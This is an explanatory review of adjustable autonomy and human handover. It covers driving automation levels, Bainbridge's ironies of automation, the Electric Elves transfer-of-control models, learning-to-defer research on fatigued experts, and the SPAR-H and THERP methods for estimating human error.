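# Human Operator Reliability and Handover in Adjustable-Autonomy Systems

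## What adjustable autonomy is and what it asks of the operator

Adjustable autonomy means that the division of decisions or control between software and people changes while a system is running. For example, a car may steer itself on a motorway and return control to the driver when roadworks begin, an autopilot may disconnect and leave the pilots to fly by hand, or a software agent may book its user's meetings but check before cancelling one. The operator is the person working with the software, whether a driver, pilot, control-room worker or office user. A handover is any transfer of control or of a decision between software and operator, in either direction. A takeover is a handover in which the operator takes control from the software.

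Adjustable autonomy appeals to designers because they don't have to automate everything. Software can handle routine work, and a person can handle whatever is too rare, too ambiguous or too expensive to program. This works only if the person is able to take over at the moment the software stops.

### Origins in space and agent research

*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024), a review of 42 robotics papers, traces the idea of adjustable autonomy to a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank on remotely controlled vehicles. That report distinguished sharing control, where human and computer are active at the same time, from trading control, where one is active and then the other. The term "adjustable autonomy" became common in the late 1990s among people building robots and software agents, who held a symposium on it in 1999.

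*Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, by Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, describes what a crewed Mars base would need from control software then under development at two NASA centres. It defines adjustable autonomy as a system's ability to move among many levels of autonomy during operation. A user, another system or the system itself can make the change. "Level" can refer to the complexity of the commands a system can execute (for a rover, finding layered rock is more complex than driving ten metres straight ahead), the number of subsystems that run by themselves, the circumstances in which software overrides the person, or how long the system runs unattended.

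Their argument rests largely on crew time. A reference plan for a 600-day stay gave each of eight crew members one hour a day for monitoring, inspection, calibration, maintenance and repair. In a 90-day closed test at Johnson Space Center, four crew members spent roughly an hour and a half each day on maintenance and repair alone, even though they had only a small part of the equipment a base would have and engineers on the ground helped round the clock. People on Earth could not steer the rovers directly, because a radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to reach Mars and return. Full autonomy was not a solution either, because nobody could program for every situation on Mars, and a controller that can request human help is simpler to build than one that must work without it.

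Dorais and colleagues wanted human intervention to be as powerful and as seldom necessary as possible. These aims conflict. On the base they imagine, the life-support software runs day and night without the crew's involvement or even knowledge while readings stay normal. A crew member who is eventually called to intervene will have been doing something else, possibly for months.

### Who makes the change

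Researchers disagree about who must change the level of autonomy for a system to count as "adjustable". *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009) reserves the word for systems in which only a human supervisor sets the level. It uses "adaptive autonomy" when only the software sets the level and "mixed initiative" when both can. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) uses the same three terms. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) instead applies "adjustable" to agents that vary their own autonomy. Its example is Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a research group, and that chose when to pass a decision to the user. Of the 42 papers that Reinmund and colleagues reviewed, 30 defined their term, and between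 them they used six terms, only sometimes as synonyms. The broad sense, in which either the human or the software may start the change, is more useful for studying operators, because the same driver may meet both kinds of change within an hour.

It still matters whether the operator or the software changes the level of autonomy, because each arrangement places a different burden on the operator. Hussein and colleagues point out that if only the operator can change the level, an overloaded operator may delegate too late. The operator may also become complacent, checking the automation less than its failure rate warrants because it has worked so far. If the software changes the level, it can switch abruptly at a bad moment, and the operator has to be ready at a time they didn't choose.

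Hardin and Goodrich compared the three arrangements in a simulated wilderness search, in which one supervisor oversaw 200 robotic searchers looking for five missing people. The supervisor classified each object the searchers found as a clue or as junk. In an experiment with 12 participants, doubling the number of junk items slowed the supervisors badly. Under mixed initiative, the average wait for a classification rose from 511 to 2,059 simulator steps. Success in finding the missing people did not fall significantly, because the searchers kept covering ground while they waited, though an experiment with so few participants could have missed a modest loss. In a follow-up with 18 participants, in which the searchers were slower and missed more, mixed initiative gave the best overall performance. These results are reassuring only for systems in which little goes wrong while the software waits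 for an answer, which is not the case for a car at speed.

### Driving levels 2, 3 and 4

For road vehicles, the standards body SAE International defines six levels of shared responsibility between driver and system, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Handovers mostly concern the middle levels. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver supervises throughout and must step in whether or not a warning sounds. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving within set conditions, and the person in the seat becomes a "fallback-ready user". Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, which reproduces SAE's table of duties, lists what this user must do: be receptive to a request to intervene, take over "in a timely manner", respond to failures elsewhere in the vehicle, and determine whether and how to bring the car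 to a safe state. At Level 4, high automation, the system reaches that safe state by itself, for example by stopping at the roadside, so safety does not depend on a person responding. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the 2021 revision of the standard recognised that a Level 3 system may also have some automated fallback, so the border between Levels 3 and 4 is not entirely sharp.

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the role the design expects of each party, not necessarily by what that party does. A driver who has stopped watching the road is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. This is reasonable for a classification, since a car's level should not change when its driver stops paying attention, but it means that the level does not show whether people perform the role.

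### One handover, step by step

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway when heavy snow begins, an example from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *levels of automation*. The system has reached its limit, and what happens next depends on the software detecting this, which it may not do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on chemical plants and similar industries, noted that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled. The operator then gets no signal, or gets one when little can be done.

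If the software does detect the limit, it issues a takeover request, such as a chime and a flashing display. The time budget runs from this request until the system stops coping or harm occurs. The request can come too late or be hard to tell from other chimes, and in some systems it can fail to arrive. Scerri and colleagues observe that an agent that transfers a decision by email may have no confirmation that the user has read the message, so the user may be responsible for a decision without knowing it.

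The driver first has to notice that the car is handing over control, and may not if asleep, wearing headphones or turned towards a child in the back seat. The driver then has to understand where the other cars are, how slippery the road is, what the car was doing and what it has just stopped doing. Researchers call this situation awareness, knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver who has been watching a film has very little of it and must build it while the car is moving. Finally, the driver has to decide whether to brake, carry on or pull over, and one who has understood only part of the situation may decide wrongly or not decide at all.

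Most driving experiments report takeover time, which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate control input, whether or not that input is a good one. A driver can seize the wheel within two seconds and swerve into the next lane. All the steps from noticing to acting must fit within the same time budget, so if the budget is ten seconds and noticing takes four, six remain for everything else.

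Later the snow stops and the driver may give control back to the system. Under SAE's table, the driver is responsible for judging when engaging the system is appropriate. The driver can engage it too early, while conditions are still outside its limits, or can wrongly believe it is engaged, which leaves nobody driving.

### Four assumptions about the operator

A design that relies on this sequence assumes that the operator has availability, alertness, skill and discipline. Availability means responding within the time budget. Alertness means being awake and attentive enough to notice the signal and make sense of the scene. Skill means being able to control the machine and knowing enough about it to choose the right action. Discipline means keeping to the assigned role and procedure, including dull tasks such as watching a road where nothing happens.

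An operator can meet some of these demands and fail others. A driver may respond promptly but be half asleep, be wide awake but out of practice, or be an excellent driver who is reading a newspaper when the role calls for supervision. Designs also differ in which demands matter most. Level 2 depends above all on alertness and discipline, because the driver may get no warning. Level 3 lets the driver stop supervising, so it depends more on availability and on recovering awareness quickly. Some designs assume less of the operator. For example, Scerri and colleagues assume that the person may answer late, badly or not at all, and build a mathematical model around that uncertainty.

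### Bainbridge's argument

Each of the four assumptions might fail for ordinary reasons, such as a bad night's sleep. Bainbridge made the stronger claim that automation itself erodes the qualities it relies on. She starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that probably includes the hardest ones.

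An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. This manual skill, especially timing, fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. When that operator does take over, something has probably gone wrong with the plant, so the job requires more skill than usual when the operator has less. Knowledge of the process also fades, since people recall readily what they use often and do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

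Operators need time to learn the current state of a process. Bainbridge wrote that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from automation at once can only act on minimal information. Continuous monitoring would in principle keep operators up to date, but Bainbridge cites laboratory work on vigilance as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms help, though someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a written log helps less than one would hope, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

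Discipline is not a reliable way to ensure that operators do their job. "Ironies of Automation" mentions one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Employers also make contradictory demands when they train operators to follow instructions but rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions run out. An operator who keeps strictly to procedure may fail in the very situation they were there to handle.

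So, in her words, automation "can make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult". The most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may therefore need the most spending on training. Reinmund and colleagues quote a later version of this idea, which the researcher Mica Endsley calls the automation conundrum. It holds that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be able to take over when they must.

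Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and plant experience and reports no new measurements. She also names conditions that ease the problem. Frequent alarms keep operators in practice. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down, and if the process changes slowly, the operator may have several minutes to work out what is happening. Her argument therefore applies most strongly to systems that seldom fail, fail quickly and cannot safely just stop, such as aircraft in flight and, arguably, cars in moving traffic.

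### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the four assumptions, each with its own weakness. Researchers use formal models to calculate what software should do given the probability that a person will respond, but that probability has to come from outside the model. Reliability calculations combine error rates, and the data on errors are patchy. Bainbridge remarked that people who had collected figures on designers' errors were reluctant to publish the figures, partly because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others.

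Experiments measure behaviour directly, but usually with participants and settings chosen for convenience. Of the 28 experiments in the review by Reinmund and colleagues, eleven used students from the researchers' own universities, five used members of the research team, and in eleven the recruitment method was unclear. Half took place in virtual environments, and only four of the 42 papers reviewed reported field tests. Most tests therefore leave out the real-world unpredictability that researchers use to justify the technology. An hour in a simulator also cannot reproduce the boredom of supervising a system that has worked for a year.

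Records from deployed systems cover real work over long periods, but the company running the system often does the counting, and smooth handovers may go unrecorded. Accident investigations reconstruct how a handover went wrong in far more detail than any log, but they start from failures, so they can't show how often handovers go wrong. Accounts of operators who improvised their way out of trouble tend to overrepresent successes, since people are more likely to retell a rescue than an improvisation that made no difference. Trials of better handover designs compare them under the same conditions, but usually end before the novelty of a new signal or display has worn off.

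## Formal models of when software should hand a decision to a person

By the late 1990s researchers had proposed several rules for when software should pass a decision to a person instead of making it alone. For example, the software might ask whenever it was uncertain or whenever a mistake could do serious harm. Scerri and colleagues object that software following such rules chooses only once whether to hand over a decision, and that earlier work commonly assumed the person would answer promptly. If the person is out of signal range, software committed to waiting for an answer waits indefinitely.

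A transfer-of-control strategy is a planned sequence that specifies who holds a decision, for how long, and what happens if no answer comes. In the strategy H(5)A, the human (H) has up to five minutes to decide, and the agent (A) decides if no answer has arrived by then. A strategy can also include D, an action that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting it concerns. In HDA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting if there is no reply, and makes the decision itself if there is still none.

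### What the model weighs

The model compares strategies using four quantities. The first is the expected quality of a decision (EQ), which combines the chance that the decision-maker chooses well with the harm a bad choice would do. EQ can change over time because a person may receive more information or have longer to think. The second is the probability of a response over time, P(t). The area under this curve up to minute five is the chance that an answer arrives within five minutes.

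The third quantity is the wait cost, W(t), the harm done by having no decision by time t. For a meeting, this is the time colleagues waste waiting for someone who may not come. The wait cost never falls, and it stops growing at a deadline. The last quantity is the effect of D, which has a drawback of its own but makes wait costs build up more slowly.

If a decision arrives at time t, its value is its quality minus the cost of having waited for it. The expected utility of a strategy averages this value over all the times at which a decision might arrive:

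$$EU = \int_0^\infty P(t)\,\bigl(EQ(t) - W(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

Here EQ and P belong to whoever holds the decision at time t. For a strategy that gives the human until time T and then lets the agent decide, the integral splits in two:

$$EU_{HA} = \int_0^T P(t)\,\bigl(EQ_H(t) - W(t)\bigr)\,dt + \bigl(EQ_A(T) - W(T)\bigr)\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt$$

The first part covers answers that arrive in time. The second multiplies the chance of no answer by the value of the agent's own late decision. If the person doesn't reply, that decision is worth less than the same decision made at the start, because W(T) has built up while the agent waited.

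Suppose the agent buys time at moment Δ by postponing the meeting by D minutes. The wait cost up to a later time t is then W(Δ) + W(t − D) − W(Δ − D), and the agent also pays the price of postponing. After a 15-minute postponement at the hour of the meeting, the next minute of waiting costs only what it would have cost a quarter of an hour earlier. (One formula in the paper's running text has two of these signs reversed, which would make waiting profitable. The signs here follow its full equations.)

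### How long to wait for an answer

In their worked application, Scerri and colleagues assume that response times are exponentially distributed, so the chance that a person who has not yet answered will do so in the next minute is the same however long they have already taken. If the average response time is m, the chance of an answer within time t is 1 − e^(−t/m).

Scerri and colleagues put the average response time at five minutes for a message on the user's workstation and an hour for one on a handheld device. A five-minute wait therefore gets an answer in 63% of cases at the workstation but only 8% on a handheld, where reaching 63% would take an hour. With a handheld, H(5)A usually means that the software does nothing for five minutes and then decides by itself.

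The paper's Lemma 1 (a lemma is a proved statement used to reach further results) gives the condition for taking a decision back. The agent should eventually do so if, at some time t before the deadline d,

$$\int_t^{d} P(t')\,W(t')\,dt' - W(t) > EQ_H(t) - EQ_A(t)$$

The left side is the expected loss from continuing to wait, and the right side is how much better the human's decision would be than the agent's. Taking control back becomes more attractive as waiting becomes more harmful, answers become less likely, or the human's advantage shrinks.

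If each minute of waiting loses the same amount and response times are exponential, an agent that was right to start waiting should keep waiting, however long the human takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each minute loses 0.1 points and the human's decision is worth 2 points more than the agent's. When the human is at the workstation, the expected wait is five minutes, which loses 0.5 points, so the agent should wait. If 20 minutes pass without a reply, the expected further wait is still five minutes, so the agent should keep waiting. When the human is using a handheld, the expected wait loses 6 points, so the agent should not ask at all.

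Scerri and colleagues defend the exponential assumption as a reasonable approximation for users who move around a building, and for them it may be. In other settings, a long silence is evidence about the person. A driver who has not reacted after ten seconds is more likely to be asleep than one the car has just alerted. When the chance of an answer falls as the silence lengthens, taking control back becomes the better choice under Lemma 1, even if the cost per minute stays the same.

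By Lemma 2, buying time is worthwhile only if it reduces expected wait costs by more than its own cost. In the exponential case, this happens mostly at moderate response rates, because someone who is very unlikely to answer probably won't use the extra time and someone who is about to answer doesn't need it. According to Lemma 3, any number of time-buying actions is optimal in some situation, so no single number is always best.

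For randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy contained more than one action in 70% of cases. When waiting carried a very small penalty, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the most capable member and leave it with that member. When the penalty was large, the agent did better by giving that member a brief chance to decide and then deciding for itself.

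### Electric Elves

The model grew out of the failure of the first version of Electric Elves, which gave each user an assistant called Friday. Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but Friday had to guess from clues such as the position of a GPS device.

Friday's first version learned from examples using decision trees, which are branching sets of rules. One tree predicted what the user would choose, and a second predicted whether the user would want to be asked. When Friday did ask, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues gathered for meetings while no word came from the absent user. The developers then added a five-minute limit, which in the notation above is H(5)A applied to every question. Performance improved, but once the system was running around the clock it made four memorable mistakes:

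- One Friday cancelled a user's meeting with the division director, having generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit expired and forced it to choose.
- A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Every postponement correctly followed a learned rule that took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
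- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after generalising from a few examples and again when the time limit expired.

Nobody gave a wrong answer in any of these cases. Two of the mistakes happened because nobody replied within five minutes, and the software then made a choice it was not competent to make. A time limit protects against an absent operator only if the software's own decision is tolerable.

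Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected utility of the main strategies in different situations. The units have no natural meaning, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Meeting and user's location | Decide at once (A) | Ask and wait indefinitely (H) | Ask, then decide (HA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small meeting, user away from department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 |
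| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.7 |
| Large meeting, user away from department | 14.6 | −200 thousand trillion | 14.6 |

The losses are enormous because the model assumes that wait costs grow exponentially, so their size is not a realistic estimate. For the large meeting with an absent user, asking first is no better than deciding at once.

The developers replaced the trees with a Markov decision process, which describes a problem mathematically as a set of states, the actions possible in each, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. A standard algorithm computes the best action for each state, taking possible futures into account. The model of each meeting had 2,800 states, which recorded such things as the time, the user's location and whether an answer had come. A fourth postponement carried an infinite penalty, and cancelling a meeting by mistake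 carried a heavy one, so Friday would ask before cancelling.

Users could also add constraints. Some users forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and a user who always answered when in the office could forbid it from acting alone while they were there. Without such constraints, the software would have needed many unanswered requests to learn about a person's availability. But all the users' constraints together, ten in total, still left most decisions to the algorithm.

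Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. It never repeated the four mistakes, and in most of its remaining errors it asked a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but the designers had chosen penalties that discouraged the original four mistakes, and there was no comparison group. Users also adapted to the software, with some coming to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

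In a test of the model's sensitivity to its assumptions, the number of states in which Friday would ask fell sharply over a narrow range as the average response time increased. With long enough response times, Friday stopped asking altogether. A designer who misjudges the response time near that range will therefore build a system that behaves quite differently from the one intended. Moderate errors in the costs mattered less, at least around the values that Electric Elves used.

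### When the person answers badly

A person can answer promptly and still be wrong. As an invented example, suppose a correct decision scores +10, an error scores −10, and waiting for the person's answer subtracts 1 point.

| Who decides | Chance of being right | Expected score before waiting | Score after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 85% | 7 | 7 (no wait) |
| Rested person | 95% | 9 | 8 |
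| Same person, tired | 80% | 6 | 5 |

The software should ask the person when they are rested but not when they are tired. The break-even point is 90%, because the person has to outperform the software by enough to offset the delay. If the software uses the rested figure on a day when the person is tired, the predicted score is 8 points but the actual score is 5, which is 2 fewer than the software would have scored alone.

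The comparison changes again if the person may not answer. Suppose the software uses H(5)A and loses the 1 point whether or not a reply comes. With the rested person at a workstation, where 63% of requests get an answer, the strategy scores about 7.3, slightly better than the software's 7. By handheld, where only 8% get an answer, it scores about 6.2, so asking is the wrong choice even though the person is alert and more accurate than the software.

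The general model can represent all of this because it treats the response as uncertain and decision quality, EQ, as a function of time. It could describe a driver whose decisions improve over the first few seconds as situation awareness returns. But in the worked application, Scerri and colleagues assume that the user's decisions are much better than Friday's or, in some cases, similar. They also assume that the quality of any given decision stays constant over time, and their Markov decision process treats every answer as correct.

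This assumption was sensible for Electric Elves, because nobody knows better than the user whether the user means to come to a meeting, and tiredness hardly affects that knowledge. It is much less safe for a driver who has to choose between braking and swerving. The model also covers only one decision at a time. Passing many decisions to the same user would make the user less likely to answer any of them promptly, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

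### Planning around an operator who may be late or wrong

Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, considers what a system should do before and during a call for help. He calls a system semi-autonomous if it can operate alone under some conditions but may need a person to complete its task. Many such systems plan without accounting for human help. A robot vacuum cleaner's plans may not include the possibility of someone carrying it upstairs. The Curiosity rover on Mars enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities and waits for engineers on Earth to make a new plan. Other systems include people's likely actions in their planning.

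Zilberstein also distinguishes live states from dead ends. In a live state, the system can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary. In a dead end, it can't reach the goal even with help, as when a rover has drained a battery it can no longer recharge. A "strong" semi-autonomous system takes human help into account when it plans and always keeps itself in a safe state until that help arrives. He proposes that planning algorithms prioritize staying in a live state over minimizing the cost of reaching the goal.

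Strength in this sense depends on the model of the person. A system that is strong when its operator always answers within a minute may be weak when the operator sometimes takes ten. Zilberstein assumes that help comes eventually, but he lists reasons why it may come late or be wrong. People's competence changes as they learn. They need time to switch from another activity, and more time when they are tired. Even highly competent people make mistakes. A strong system would need to override human actions that lead to dead ends and have harmless actions to take while it waits for help.

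An expected-utility calculation can obscure whether a system has a safe way to wait for a person. Electric Elves could almost always postpone a meeting while it waited for an answer, because a postponed meeting is merely annoying. A car in the fast lane has fewer harmless ways to wait, so its designers have to make sure it has one before it asks for help, for example by having it slow down early. Zilberstein's paper is mainly a research agenda. It reports no experiments, and he wrote that robust planning techniques for these systems were "sorely lacking".

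### Learning how much autonomy a person will allow

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes software that chooses an action and a level of autonomy together. At the lowest of four levels, a person performs the action. At the second, the software asks for approval before acting. At the third, it acts while a person watches and can override it, and at the fourth, it acts with no one watching.

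The software keeps a feedback profile, its estimate of how likely the person is to approve, refuse, override or do nothing in each situation. It uses this profile to predict the cost of each level of autonomy, including the cost to the person, and updates the profile after every response. The software may use only certain levels, and it must get a person's permission before trying any other. The paper calls this gated exploration.

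In a simulated test of the method, a delivery robot had to learn which doors and crossings it could manage alone. It asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions in its first run and had stopped asking by its hundredth. By the 150th run, after about 275 feedback signals, it performed 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. In a second simulation, a car learned to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It could stop and ask permission before entering that lane, but it could not safely wait for an answer once there, so in that lane it began with a person either driving or standing by to override it.

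In one respect, these results depend on stronger assumptions about the person than those of Scerri and colleagues. Basich and colleagues assume that the person gives nearly the same answer to the same question each time, and that the underlying pattern of answers doesn't change. They admit that this is unrealistic while people are still learning what the system can do, but they expect the answers to settle down as long as the system's abilities stay fixed. This covers an operator who is gaining experience, but not one who is careful every morning and careless every night, because that operator's answers never settle down.

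At the supervised level, the model records no feedback when the software acts and the person does nothing, and repeated silence lowers the estimated chance of an override. But a supervisor may be silent because the action was good or because they weren't looking. An inattentive person can therefore teach the software that its actions are acceptable. Gated exploration offers some protection, since a person still has to approve a move to a higher level, but that person may be relying on the same record of silence. The model also leaves out the transfer of control, so its results don't account for the time a person spends noticing a request and understanding the situation.

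### Estimating the operator's current state

More recent models represent the person's condition explicitly. The review *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a planner that models a co-worker's capacity, knowledge and motivation and replans when it detects a change in them. It also describes a robot that infers how much a person trusts it and adapts its plans to maintain or raise that trust. This robot uses a partially observable Markov decision process, which extends the method used in Electric Elves to cases where the software has to estimate the state from indirect evidence.

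*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) applies the same method to a robot exploring partly unknown terrain under a remote operator, who can help by suggesting points to steer towards. The hidden state includes the operator's expertise and whether help is likely to improve progress. The software predicts how the robot will do alone and how it will do with help. This accounts for the possibility that asking at a bad moment adds to the operator's workload without helping the robot.

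*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) bases the decision to switch control on the expected costs of human and autonomous control and on how readily the operator overrides the software. The less inclined the operator is to override, the larger the advantage of human control must be before control changes hands. The paper presents this as realistic, since an alert operator steps in early while a tired or trusting one lets the system continue. This is a plausible description of behaviour but a poor guide for design, because when fatigue makes the operator slow to intervene, the software stays in control for longer just when the software's performance is getting worse.

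The most direct treatment of fatigue comes from research on learning to defer. Researchers train a classifier, software that sorts cases such as X-ray images into categories, together with a component that decides which cases to send to an expert. The ideal rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right about a case as the classifier's best guess. This is the transfer-of-control model's comparison of EQ for human and agent, assuming that the expert is certain to answer and that waiting does no harm. Most versions, however, treat the expert's reliability as fixed.

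Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, replace that fixed reliability with a curve, in which a simulated expert's accuracy rises during a warm-up and then declines as cases accumulate. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100%, has fallen to 85% by the time the expert has handled 37.5% of the session's cases, and continues down towards 70%. After the warm-up, each case sent to the expert lowers accuracy on later ones. It can therefore be better for the software to handle easy cases itself and save the expert for hard ones, within set limits on the expert's workload.

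In tests on four datasets, this method was consistently more accurate than existing ones for the same division of work. But the simulated experts tired along the kind of curve the method assumes, so the tests show how much software could gain if people tired this way, not whether they do. Zhang and colleagues also assume that only the cases sent to experts tire them and that experts don't recover within a session. These assumptions may suit a radiologist working through a stack of images, but they don't suit a driver supervising an automated car, who can tire from long, monotonous watching without being handed any decisions.

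*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) estimates an expert's current reliability from whether their recent answers were right, without assuming a particular shape for the decline. It uses a neural network that retains information from earlier cases. In one test, the simulated experts followed accuracy curves taken from real people labelling images. Nine of those people had passed the dataset's attention checks but were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of their sessions than in the first. The method did better than standard learning to defer on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, although all the experts were simulated.

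Once deployed, the software can check the expert's answers only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring because the expert seems tired, it gets no evidence that the expert has recovered. It may have learned a regular pattern in training, such as an improvement after lunch, but it cannot observe an unexpected improvement. Mou and colleagues also consider feedback that arrives late, is wrong or never comes. An expert who handles many cases a day at least leaves a record that others can check later, while a driver who takes over once a month leaves almost no history to learn from. Even after a safe takeover, it may be unclear whether the driver made a good decision or was lucky.

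## Error-probability calculations and what standards assume about operators

A transfer-of-control model needs a figure for how often the person decides wrongly. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have produced such figures for decades, because estimates of the risk of a serious accident must include the chance that the crew misreads a fault or opens the wrong valve. The basic quantity in their field, human reliability analysis, is the human error probability, the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error. If operators misread a gauge 3 times in 300 readings, the probability is 0.01.

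Analysts can estimate how often operators misread gauges by counting errors, but emergencies are too rare for this method. For emergencies, they usually start from a general error probability and adjust it for the circumstances.

### The SPAR-H calculation

SPAR-H is a widely used method of this kind. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues set it out in a 2005 manual, NUREG/CR-6883, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The analyst first decides whether a task is diagnosis (working out what is wrong) or action (carrying out a step). A diagnosis has a nominal error probability of 0.01 and an action 0.001. If a task involves both, the analyst calculates the two probabilities separately and adds them.

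The analyst then rates eight "performance shaping factors", and each rating has a multiplier. A normal rating multiplies the figure by 1. For diagnosis, the other ratings and their multipliers are as follows.

| Factor | Multipliers for diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Available time | 10 if barely adequate, 0.1 or 0.01 if there is time to spare; failure certain if inadequate |
| Stress | 2 if high, 5 if extreme |
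| Complexity | 2 if moderate, 5 if high, 0.1 if the diagnosis is obvious |
| Experience and training | 10 if low, 0.5 if high |
| Procedures | 5 if poor, 20 if incomplete, 50 if missing, 0.5 if designed to aid diagnosis |
| Displays and controls | 10 if poor, 50 if missing or misleading, 0.5 if good |
| Fitness for duty | 5 if degraded; failure certain if unfit |
| Work processes | 2 if poor, 0.8 if good |

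Suppose an operator has barely enough time to diagnose a fault (10), is under high stress (2) and is tired after a long shift, which counts as degraded fitness (5). The multipliers combine to 100, and 100 × 0.01 is 1, so the operator would be certain to fail. With a slightly worse rating the "probability" would exceed 1. When three or more factors make performance worse, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction formula:

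$$HEP = \frac{NHEP \times PSF}{NHEP \times (PSF - 1) + 1}$$

NHEP is the nominal error probability and PSF is the product of the multipliers. Here the result is 1 / (0.01 × 99 + 1), or about 0.50, so a diagnosis that normally fails once in a hundred attempts fails about half the time.

The formula amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability. The nominal odds are 1 to 99, and a hundredfold increase makes them 100 to 99, which is just over even. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1.

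Because the correction applies only from the third bad factor onwards, adding a bad factor can lower the calculated error probability. Barely adequate time and low training each multiply the probability by 10, which together bring it to 1. Adding high stress triggers the correction, and the result falls to 0.67. An analyst would presumably notice this, but it shows that the formula keeps the arithmetic within bounds and doesn't describe how a tired or frightened person thinks.

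SPAR-H's eight factors cover much of what an operator needs for a handover. Available time bears on availability, fitness for duty on alertness, training on skill, and work processes partly on discipline. But an analyst has to rate these factors, so the calculation can represent a tired operator only if the analyst expects one. A single rating for the task also can't represent an operator who starts a night shift alert and ends it barely awake. SPAR-H describes trained control-room crews, who have written procedures and colleagues. A driver alone in a car has neither, so its multipliers are only illustrative for driving.

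### Two people checking are not twice as safe

A common remedy for an unreliable operator is to add a second one. If two supervisors each miss one fault in 100 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same fault in one case out of 10,000. But their errors are unlikely to be independent when they sit in the same room, look at the same display and trust each other to be paying attention.

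SPAR-H's treatment of this problem comes from an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), whose handbook Swain and Guttmann published in 1983. THERP defines five levels of dependence, each with an equation for the probability that a second task fails if the first has failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) lists the equations, in which P is the error probability of the second task considered alone. The right-hand columns below apply them to the two supervisors.

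| Dependence | Chance that the second fails too | With P = 0.01 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19P) / 20 | 0.06 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) / 7 | 0.15 | about 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + P) / 2 | 0.505 | about 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Under high dependence, the second supervisor therefore only halves the risk that remains after the first. Choosing a better second supervisor hardly helps. Even if that person alone would miss only one fault in 1,000, the pair would still miss about one in 200, because the equation never puts the second supervisor's chance of missing a fault that the first has missed below a half. Giving the two people different information or separate rooms would improve safety more, provided it lowered the dependence between them.

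Analysts choose the level of dependence by judging how closely the tasks are related and how near they are in time and place. The same equations apply to successive tasks by one person, such as misreading a display and then choosing the wrong response. A long chain of supposedly independent checks can produce an implausibly low probability of failure, so many analysts also set a minimum for the combined probability.

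Yang and Park point out that the weights in the equations (5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high) had no documented basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park estimated the weights from records of students starting up a simulated reactor. They chose students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. Across eight example pairs of actions, the estimated dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, mostly well above the weights for low and moderate dependence. For one pair, 12 students performed both actions. Three failed the first, and one of those three also failed the second, which gives an estimate of 33%. If that one student had got the second action right, the estimate would have been zero. Yang and Park took the basic error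 probability in the calculation, 0.001, from SPAR-H.

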